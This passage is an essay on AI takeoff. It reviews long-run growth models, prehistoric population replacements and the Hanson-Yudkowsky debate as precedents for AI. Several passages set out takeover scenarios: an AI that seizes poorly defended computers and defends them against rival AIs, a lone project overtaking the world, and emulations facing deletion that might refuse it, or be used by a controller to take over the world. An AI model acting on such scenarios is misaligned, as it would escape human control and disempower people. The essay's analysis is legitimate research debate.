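Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Kremer writes that Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, about 680 square kilometres in area, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have had only a one in 24 chance of ending up in this order.

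This is some of the best evidence that the number of people in contact with one another affects the pace of invention. But there are only a few regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, including more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The model also gets some magnitudes wrong. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of his estimate. This fit also required assuming that people were about six times as inventive as his comparison of growth rates had implied.

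All these populations had the same kind of brain. If Kremer is right, the pace of invention can vary enormously while Yudkowsky's protected level stays fixed.

### Hanson's sequence of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson divided history into a few growth modes, each with a steady doubling time, because he thought they described the record better than one smooth curve. He replaced Deevey's prehistoric population figures with two newer estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, from genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman later noticed that the half-million figure seemed to contain a mistake, since the area and population density in the original study imply nearly ten million people.

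Hanson first added several exponential curves together. The slowest one dominates at the start because it begins with the largest share of output, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. He chose the curves that came closest to the data on a logarithmic scale, so that a 10% error counted equally in every era. Four exponentials missed the data by an average of 1.8%, whereas the best hyperbola missed by 10% and became infinite in 2004. The exponentials fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

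One of the four curves doubled every 58 years and matched no obvious era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a second model, with three curves and a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. If x and y are the output of an old and a new mode, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the growth modes are simply added together. The transition between modes is abrupt when a is large and gradual when a is near zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it. Hanson preferred this model and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

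| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times |

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of them gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Within six years of a new mode's first noticeable effect, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

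Hanson was much less sure of the date. If the industrial era ended after as much growth as the hunting or farming era, the next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

The forecast of a few weeks is less precise than it looks, because it relies on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which nobody has ever recorded for the world economy. Hanson inferred that rate using a formula that treated the transition to industry as half finished. The formula implied that output would be doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020, but by Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. With 19 years as the doubling time for industry, the speed-up over farming is about 48 times, and another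 speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to about five months.

The 150-fold speed-up is doubtful for a different reason, because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. Hanson himself says the two are not directly comparable. Without that speed-up, he has two others from which to predict a third.

He did test the models against the past. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it predicted that industry would not take over until 2060. The first result is impressive, but the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so the model only had to extend an existing growth mode. The test doesn't show that it could have predicted a new one.

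### Roodman's random histories

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the 1960 model that Thorstad uses as a warning. It projected that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a paper from the same month as the supposed doomsday, derives von Foerster's law from a model in which people become more productive as their numbers grow. The derivation assumes this effect is small, and the paper notes that this assumption fails as the predicted date of infinite population approaches. The feedback is stronger in the full equation than in the approximation, so growth would still become infinite, and even sooner.

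Roodman, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether smooth acceleration could explain world output once he allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In simplified form, his model is:

growth rate = s yᴮ + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady decay. The exponent B equals r − 1 from the basic growth equation, so growth is hyperbolic when B is above 0. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. At that value, ignoring decay and shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

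In this model, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows, so a small difference early on can shift later events by thousands of years. Roodman ran the model twenty times from 10,000 BC. In one run growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in some it still had not by AD 5000. Actual history stayed mostly near the middle of the range.

Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. The median becomes 2041 if Roodman adds Deevey's three prehistoric estimates, and 2175 if he models population instead of output. According to the model, the chance that growth never explodes is one in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman doesn't think it is right all the way to infinity.

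He also found that the equation errs in the same direction for several dates in a row, whereas random shocks should scatter the highs and lows. For each date he fitted the model only to earlier data, then checked where the actual figure fell in the range it predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The figures since 1960 have been low in the predicted range. Growth accelerated more in the nineteenth century than the earlier trend implied, and less in recent decades.

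Open Philanthropy's later report on explosive growth attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. Roodman is not convinced that this fully explains steady growth. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew at a steady 1.7% a year. He points out that standard economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth, which economists usually obtain by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. Two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that steady growth will continue.

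When Roodman set the model's starting date at one million years ago, it implied a 97.8% chance that human growth would never take off. He suspects that no single set of parameters can describe people both before and after they had language, so he prefers to start in 10,000 BC. In doing so, he accepts that the curve has at least one break.

### One acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the record offers very little support for steadily accelerating growth before modern times. He traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what he believes is a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

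Garfinkel used population estimates up to 1700 to calculate the exponent that Roodman calls B, and found a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth. He also looked at archaeological studies that track population using radiocarbon-dated remains. Several show a burst of growth in one region, which the researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming there. A series of such local bursts could add up to a smooth curve for the world population.

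The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an exchange below the post, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he argued that the best remaining data, those since 1500, show growth accelerating over several centuries, and that three exponentials fit them badly. He also thought that historians see separate revolutions partly because they expect to, and that a model with more adjustable parameters should be preferred only if it fits much better.

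Garfinkel replied that the period after 1500 was unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the rise in population. He also saw no reason to expect a messy transition to follow a simple formula. He found a break plausible because farming and industrial economies differ in many ways, including their sources of energy and how fast news travels. Christiano answered that many differences make a sudden break less likely, unless something made them all change together.

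Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, although any value above zero leads to a singularity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, since his own model had failed to explain the nineteenth century, but he did not think this implied a more stable future. If each of Hanson's modes is about a hundred times faster than the last, the economy could double in hours or less in the mode after next, and growth in the series also heads towards infinity.

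Newer work hasn't settled the dispute. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) collects 206 population figures going back to 12,000 BC, but the figures for earlier periods scatter widely, and precise data begin only in 1950. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by the population against the date, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that reaches zero when population would become infinite. From 1700 to 2000 the line is close to straight and, if extended, would reach zero in 2030, but it has since begun to bend towards a population peak. Growth before 1700 follows a different and much slower curve. One side can therefore cite the sharp change around 1700, and the other the three centuries of smooth acceleration that followed.

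*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues for a third pattern, in which productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages, and those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls between these increases, which fits neither Kremer's curve nor Hanson's. Total output need not grow in a straight line, because it also depends on the number of workers and the amount of machinery.

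On balance, there is strong evidence for at least two large rises in the growth rate but only weak evidence about what happened between them. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with continuous acceleration. That seems fair for the period since 1500 but too generous for the ten thousand years before that.

### Farming against writing

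In his 2008 essay "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson used this record to test Yudkowsky's view that changes to the meta level bring the great accelerations. He objected that writing did not cause farming. He also argued that, on this view, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, whereas he thought all three speed-ups were about the same size.

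Hanson's growth modes seem to support him, with speed-ups of about 150, 250 and 145. But the figure for the first humans is doubtful because it compares brains with economies, and Hanson admitted in the essay that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. The population estimates don't settle the question either. Roodman dates modern language to between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, and Deevey's nearest estimates are for 300,000 BC and 25,000 BC, so a very large jump could have begun and ended between them without showing up.

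The evidence on whether writing sped up population growth is also weak. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.069% a year in the thousand years before 3000 BC, around the time writing appeared, and by 0.066% and 0.062% a year in the next two millennia. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that writing made no difference, but they are among the numbers that Garfinkel traced to one speculative paragraph.

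Hanson's case is strongest on farming, since the roughly fiftyfold rise in population growth is too large to be an error in the data. Yudkowsky replied that he had not even thought of farming when considering major innovations. He allowed that farming "may have hit back to the meta level" by multiplying the number of people, since people could put in more resources and get more invention out.

Kremer's model describes that mechanism, so Yudkowsky's reply is a plausible account of what happened. But the reply weakens his theory as a guide to history. If having more people counts as a change to the meta level, then every century of population growth includes such a change, and writing and science no longer stand out. Hanson replied that unless past changes to the meta level can be linked to the speed-ups historians observe, the past gives no reason to expect a speed-up from a future change.

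Population, technology and output all rose together, so growth rates alone can't show which one drove the others. Kremer found that certain exponential functions of the date could replace population in his analysis and fit the data equally well. He rejected them because he could think of few economic variables that had grown that way. His judgement is sensible, but it comes from economic theory rather than from the data.

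### Whether another rise is due

The two or three past accelerations show that the growth rate can change by a large factor, but they are too few to show how often it does. Christiano uses them as a base rate and estimates a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, with a lower chance after decades of slow growth. Garfinkel thinks the causes were so different each time that people may be ignorant about the next one.

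The equations can also produce a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy accelerated much as before, then collapsed when the resources ran out. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most likely cause of another explosion in growth.

To explain the earlier jumps, Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, and that it then grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy for a long time before it affects total output. People could therefore watch for a sector that is growing much faster than the economy around it. Scientific journals, for instance, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. But most fast-growing sectors slow down as they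 reach the limits of the surrounding economy, so such growth is at best a hint of a new mode.

Christiano thinks AI could follow the same course. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth once it made up a tenth of the total, and a year or two later it would add ten. Before then, world output figures would look almost normal.

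## Who was displaced in earlier transitions

World totals can't show who gained and who lost when growth accelerated. Population rose much faster once farming began, but in most of Europe the people who multiplied were newcomers, and the foragers already there left few descendants. Anyone who treats human progress as a precedent for AI also has to ask what happened to people outside the faster-growing group.

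Hanson thinks the gains have spread more widely with each transition. Yudkowsky takes his examples from the two oldest transitions, the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, in which the winners shared almost nothing. In their collected debate, Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%.

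### Why the gains might spread

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, accepts that early adopters of a new growth mode gain an advantage, but argues that the advantage has shrunk each time. One reason he suggests is that leaders have had fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. On his figures, the hunting economy took about 9,000 human generations to double, the farming economy about 36, and the industrial economy less than one. If a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the doubling time, it has spanned fewer generations in each new economy.

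Groups have also become better at sharing information. When groups can't learn from one another, a useful discovery spreads only if the people who have it displace the people who don't. Groups now depend on one another over larger areas, which makes it harder for one to displace another. Hanson's example is Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders.

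Hanson considers the trends in information and interdependence fairly robust, but admits that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. For AI, that argument may support the opposite conclusion. If a program takes an hour to copy itself and the economy doubles every month, about 700 generations pass in each doubling, roughly twenty times as many as in the farming era.

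In his debate post "Friendliness Factors", Hanson asks what determines how far the best of several competing firms gets ahead. The gap is large if past success makes future success easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is smaller if firms buy parts from one another, use common standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. He thinks the gains from farming and industry spread mainly because information leaked much more easily than before.

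Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added to it. His additions included how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and whether a winner can keep others from using what it has. Two firms can use the same design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

Hanson doubts that one secret insight is enough to win. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most innovation consists of many small improvements, with occasional bigger ones. If one insight were enough, leaks would also matter less.

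He later used this view to criticize Bostrom's scenario of a single AI project that overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson asked what would let one small project improve software faster than everyone else combined. The project could use its better software to make further improvements, but that gives it little advantage if others can use the software almost as well. It could hide its work to stop others from building on it, but it would then give up the money it could earn by selling that work. Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so the project would have to improve a great many of them at once. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it alone.

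This argument is strong against a lone project in a basement, but weaker against a company that already has a large share of the world's computing power and skilled researchers. Large language models also don't fit well with Hanson's picture of intelligence, because one general training method made them better at translation, programming and law at the same time. But that method did spread to many companies, as one would expect from his argument about leaks.

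### The first replicator and the first human minds

In "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky describes the universe before life as a place where nothing built on earlier success. If one star burned longer than others, the next star to form did not burn longer as a result. Then a molecule, or a ring of chemicals that helped one another form, began copying itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of these errors made the copies better at copying themselves. Those copies became more common and produced further variations.

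The first replicator weighed far less than any mountain, but it was the only thing carrying out a cumulative search, and it had nothing to share improvements with. Yudkowsky writes that all life today descends from it, and "none from the mountains and hills".

Hanson agreed with this history. It is an imperfect precedent for AI because the replicator had no competitors of its own kind, whereas any AI project has rivals looking for similar improvements. Yudkowsky's other example does include near rivals.

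"Surprised by Brains" is an imaginary argument between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and have just noticed the first humans. The believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The skeptic asks why chimpanzees won't keep up, arguing that they share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The skeptic adds that even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, humans should still trade with them because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade if each specializes in what it is relatively best at. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can give in return is worth.

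Hanson replied that the gap between humans and chimpanzees grew so large because useful genes rarely cross between species. Once early humans had better brains, the improvement could spread only as humans did. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limited the lead of the first people to have them. He asked what barrier would stop innovations from continuing to spread this way.

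Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. He argued that an intelligence explosion would come mainly from improvements to the AI's own thinking. People can't install better algorithms in their brains, so they could not use these improvements even if AIs traded them with each other. Hanson then asked why a discovery made by one AI would not soon reach other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would fight when it could trade.

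Yudkowsky was talking mainly about human outsiders, and Hanson about rival AIs. Both replies could be right if improvements spread freely among AIs and left people behind.

### Other human species

Chimpanzees survived the rise of humans in shrinking forests, while our closer relatives died out. When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and a related group, the Denisovans, lived in other parts of Asia. Neanderthals disappear from the fossil record around 40,000 years ago, and ours is now the only human species.

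The species boundary that Hanson described was not quite closed between Neanderthals and modern humans, who had children together. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The two groups may also have learned from each other, but the Neanderthals still died out as a separate people.

The Neanderthals' disappearance supports Yudkowsky less clearly than it first appears to, because nobody has shown that modern humans replaced them by having better brains. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, changes in climate, interbreeding and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed.

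### Foragers and farmers in Europe

The evidence for farming is much better. Archaeologists argued for decades over whether it spread across Europe because foragers learned from their neighbours or because farmers moved in. Seeds, pots and animal bones can look much the same either way. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, a 2025 genetic study, describes how ancient DNA shifted the debate decisively towards migration. The early farmers of central Europe differed genetically from the foragers there, and researchers traced the farmers' ancestry to western Anatolia and the Aegean.

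*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) estimated how often foragers took up farming. Its simulated people moved about, had children, competed for food and sometimes learned to farm from those around them. The rate of learning that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 people from the period was about 0.1% a year, so at the edge of the advance only one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. At least 98% of matings were between two farmers or two foragers. Earlier studies had found that ancestry from the farmers exceeded 75% across Europe.

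Slightly more learning would have greatly changed Europeans' ancestry. In the simplest version of the simulation, when the learning rate was above 0.3%, the incoming farmers contributed less than half of the final ancestry across most of the map. Farming would still have advanced at about the same speed, roughly a kilometre a year, but most Europeans would have descended from foragers who had adopted it.

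Ancestry doesn't show how the foragers' numbers fell. If farmers lived about twenty times as densely as foragers, as LaPolice and colleagues assumed, growing farming populations could have greatly outnumbered the foragers without killing anyone. Violence, disease and the loss of hunting grounds could each have left a similar genetic record.

Denmark is an especially useful test of Hanson's argument because its foragers had so long to learn to farm. Farming arrived there about 5,900 years ago, more than a thousand years after it reached central Europe. Before then, Danish foragers acquired unusual axes that suggest exchange with farmers south of the Baltic. But *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 skeletons spanning about 7,300 years and found that ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly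 when farming began. Only some of the later farmers had ancestry from the local foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total ancestry.

Dragsholm Man, who lived around the time of the transition, had forager ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and was buried with a farmer's goods. So at least one forager joined the new economy, but few foragers passed their ancestry on to later generations.

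About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea replaced the Danish farmers in turn. The local farmers contributed only 3% to 18% of the ancestry of the people who followed, but this time diet did not noticeably change. One group can therefore replace another without bringing a new growth mode, so it is risky to credit farming alone for the earlier replacement.

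Britain's foragers had a similar warning, since farming reached the nearby continent a millennium before it appeared in Britain around 4000 BC. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and Booth, 2019) studied DNA from 6 foragers and 67 early farmers. It concluded that immigrants brought farming to Britain and rejected adoption by local foragers as the main process.

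Foragers fared better in some other regions. In Iberia, *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* reports that the foragers' share of ancestry rose from about 9% to 20% after the first mixing with farmers. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* finds that the two groups mixed repeatedly over three thousand years. East of the Baltic, according to *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region*, foragers persisted through the early and middle Neolithic without mixing with central European farmers. *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* finds that when groups who kept animals settled in the north-east Baltic in the third millennium BC, foragers lived alongside them for nearly a thousand years and continued to hunt and fish.

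Hanson is right that no single group monopolized farming. Several genetically distinct populations in the Fertile Crescent took it up, and the foragers of Anatolia became farmers. But newcomers almost completely replaced the foragers of Denmark and Britain, even though these foragers had lived near farmers for a thousand years and, in Denmark, had probably traded with them.

### Early and late industrializers

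Industry spread differently. Angus Maddison's estimates suggest that income per person in Britain was about 60% higher than in Germany in 1820 and about 35% higher in 1913, which supports Hanson's claim that Britain did not pull away from the rest of Western Europe.

The income gap between Britain and both India and China widened between 1820 and 1913. British incomes went from about three times Indian incomes to about seven times, and from about three times Chinese incomes to about nine times. Average income rose slightly in India and fell slightly in China, so most of the widening came from growth in Britain. The early figures are rough. Britain also ruled most of India at the time, so the effects of slow industrialization can't be separated from those of colonial rule using these figures.

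Some countries later closed the gap. Japan's income per person was less than a third of Britain's in 1913, but by 1990 it was higher. Japan could import machines, send students abroad and copy foreign institutions, while Danish foragers seem to have done nothing comparable on a large scale.

These cases broadly fit Hanson's trend. Other human species disappeared, most European foragers left a small share of later ancestry, and the peoples who industrialized late survived but became relatively poor and often lost their independence. But there are only three cases, and each involves a different kind of loss. It is also unclear where AI belongs in the series. The trend is encouraging if people can adopt AI as Japan adopted industry, but the Neanderthals may be a closer precedent if people can only watch machines improve.

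Accepting the analogy with human progress is therefore no reason to feel safe. The analogy may be evidence against a takeover by one AI or one company, but a transition can have many winners and still go badly for everyone outside it. Thousands of farming communities shared the gains from agriculture, but foragers lost their land to them.

### Rival developers

The prospects of companies and countries that want to build AI themselves depend heavily on how well a leader can keep its methods secret. A reader of Hanson's 2008 post pointed out that farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide because other people can work out how to reproduce them from the results. A program that stays on its owner's server is much harder to reverse-engineer. The reader therefore expected AI to create more inequality than farming or industry did.

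Trade doesn't necessarily spread the method either. Yudkowsky observed that many software companies keep their code private and sell services based on it. A company can likewise let customers use an AI over the internet without giving them the AI itself, which partly answers Hanson's point that a secretive project gives up income. The secret can still get out if employees change jobs or thieves copy the files. A stolen AI works as well as the original if the thief has enough computers to run it.

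Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought a leading project might prefer to wait before selling anything. His example was the first project to make affordable emulations, which are working software copies of human brains. If the project sold the technology, competitors would soon learn how it worked and drive down the price. It could gain far more by first improving the technology in private, using the emulations themselves to research how to make cheaper ones.

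Hanson replied that using your own product is not free, because you give up what someone else would have paid for it. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow the money to catch up. Shulman answered that lenders need secure property rights, and that nobody could force a company to repay its debts once it had come through an intelligence explosion. Miller's point works well when the leader is months ahead in an ordinary market, but badly if the lead grows so fast that the leader no longer has to obey the courts.

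### Everyone else

A Danish forager could have learned to plant barley, but most people will never build an AI, and they can't upgrade their own brains to match one. They can still use AI, trade with it or own part of it.

Hanson expects trade and integration to protect people from violence. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that wars usually break out between largely separate nations or ethnic groups. Tall people don't fear that short people will murder them in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. He concludes that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. The evidence from Europe gives this some support, since farmers there had rarely had children with the foragers they replaced. But it also suggests that trade without closer ties may protect people very little.

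Hanson writes that if machines could do every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade, not that a person's share will pay for food. Hanson also expects whoever moves first to gain large advantages, with investors making huge numbers of copies of a few especially productive minds. He thinks humans could still live comfortably if they owned even a small part of the new wealth, since the value of land and businesses would grow about as fast as the economy.

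*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that the Industrial Revolution changed what counted as capital. Until then, capital had mostly meant farmland and the tenants who worked it, and landowners lost control of the economy as it industrialized. People who own shares and houses today could similarly lose their position if AI makes some other asset decisive.

Shulman also questioned whether human owners would keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario. Emulations would have to rent the computers they ran on, and as improved versions took their work, millions would face deletion because they could no longer pay the rent. The owners would keep their wealth only if the emulations accepted this, even though the emulations would together be more numerous and more capable than the people they worked for. If someone did find a way to make them that obedient, Shulman argued,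 whoever controlled them could use that obedience to take over the world.

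## Comparisons with apes and experiments on accumulated knowledge

The farmers who replaced most of Denmark's foragers had the same kind of brain as the foragers, so their advantage came from what they knew and how they lived. Humans differ from chimpanzees both in their brains, which are larger and work differently, and in having cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone.

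Yudkowsky's argument about the protected level depends on how much of the gap between humans and apes comes from better brains and how much from culture. If better brains explain most of it, an AI that improves the design of its own mind is doing something far more powerful than farmers or scientists ever did. If culture explains most of it, people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without changing the protected level, and it is less clear how much an AI would gain by changing it.

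### What fossils suggest about better brains

Natural selection has no foresight, and it preserves a genetic change only if the change helps its carriers leave more descendants. Yudkowsky argues that this crude process still kept improving our ancestors' brains without any clear sign of diminishing returns. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

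He thinks this is a reason to expect a lot from a mind that works on itself. Natural selection applied steady pressure from outside and produced steady gains. A mind that used each gain to look for the next would apply increasing pressure, which is one reason he expects self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate explosively.

Three fossils are weak evidence, because nobody can measure how much more intelligent each species was than the one before. Yudkowsky concedes this, but he thinks the tools, campfires and growing skulls in the record look like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also argues that if intelligence had diminishing returns, other species would have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous and none has gained a large lead over the rest that way, whereas only one species has come to dominate through intelligence.

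He also argues from brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 5% less energy. If extra thinking had little value, brains should have shrunk after such mutations, leaving more energy for other organs. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Similarly, when light bulbs become more efficient, people can buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

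This shows that the returns had not run out, but it doesn't show how large they were. Yudkowsky thinks most of the improvement came from better algorithms, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection, and humans would probably have evolved much sooner if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough. He adds that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests there has been no strong recent pressure towards larger ones.

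His most precise argument concerns single mutations. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. Evolution would therefore have slowed sharply if improvements to the brain had become much less valuable.

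However, s measures reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky allows that sexual selection could have made small differences in intelligence unusually valuable, if everyone wanted the cleverest partner available. Any contest between people could have the same effect, since someone slightly better at outwitting the neighbours may gain as much in a clever population as in a dull one. The reproductive advantage of each mutation could then stay high even as the mutations added less ability. An AI designing a better AI would not get this extra advantage from small gains in ability.

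There is also only one case to study. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our history may make the process look easier than it is. Yudkowsky lists this bias among the things a full analysis would have to correct.

### How to divide the credit

Unlike chimpanzees, humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky points out that the more people credit writing or larger populations for this difference, the less they can credit better brains.

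But if brains and culture multiply each other's effects, we can't say how much of human progress comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width. A more useful question for AI is what happens when either brains or culture changes and the other stays the same.

Apes gain little from human teaching. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay whose subtitle says that our universe has already had "its one and only foom", remarks that chimpanzees trained in sign language parse sentences less well than text games on 1980s home computers did. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. So human culture needs something like a human brain, but that doesn't mean the next improvement to the brain would bring as large a gain.

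Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that the foom has in some sense already happened, and "it was us". In his view, human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer, and without culture people would not be much smarter than apes. Language linked these brains, so what one person learned no longer died with them. He thinks this transition can happen only once, and that AI systems can't repeat it because they learn from the recorded thoughts of people who have already made it.

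In 2013, Yudkowsky considered a similar argument, that going from passing on none of what you learn to passing on 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 99%, because only the first step allows knowledge to build up. He is willing to believe that humans crossed such a threshold, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way across. He asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if the first step mattered most. People still can't copy a skill from one head to another or produce a thousand Einsteins, but software could do the equivalent of both.

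A reader of Cannell's essay made a simpler objection, that Einstein achieved far more than other physicists with a brain of roughly the same size and the same culture, so better algorithms must help a good deal even after the transition. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He accepted that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but attributed part of the difference to an early start and years of concentration. These comparisons are very loose, but they are among the few that hold culture roughly constant while brains vary.

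*The Curve of Capability* explains the size of the human jump differently. Like Thorstad, it holds that each equal step in ability usually requires doubling the resources. Human brains broke this rule when they tripled in size and went from almost no symbolic reasoning to a fully general kind. The essay attributes this to the uneven abilities of apes, which already had excellent vision, movement and social skills, so adding the one missing ability made all the others far more useful. It concludes that AI could jump in the same way only if researchers neglected some key ability for a long time and then suddenly supplied it.

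The essay argued that AI was not lopsided in this way. That is harder to defend now that language models do some expert tasks very well and fail at some tasks that people find easy. If the lack of one ability is limiting many of their skills, adding it could have a large effect, even though many people are looking for it.

### What natural selection was favouring

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) responds to the evolutionary argument by claiming that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly favoured being good at it. A chimpanzee's life, he argues, depends very little on inventing things or passing on knowledge. He concludes that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, and that we should not be surprised that a large jump followed once those abilities began to matter.

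Selection also acts mainly on individuals. A group gains a great deal when its members teach one another, but the teacher may gain almost nothing. AI developers, by contrast, will look for anything that makes their systems more useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly continuously, without a jump like the one from apes to humans.

He still forecasts unusually fast growth. He predicts world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling alone would require growth of about 19% a year.

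Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection never favoured humans for building nuclear plants either. It favoured chipping flint and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Only a limited number of genes can have changed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He inferred that a fairly small design change can open up a huge range of abilities at once, regardless of which abilities selection favoured.

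He agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim directly at general ability. But he thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and then dismissing the one relevant case because its circumstances were different.

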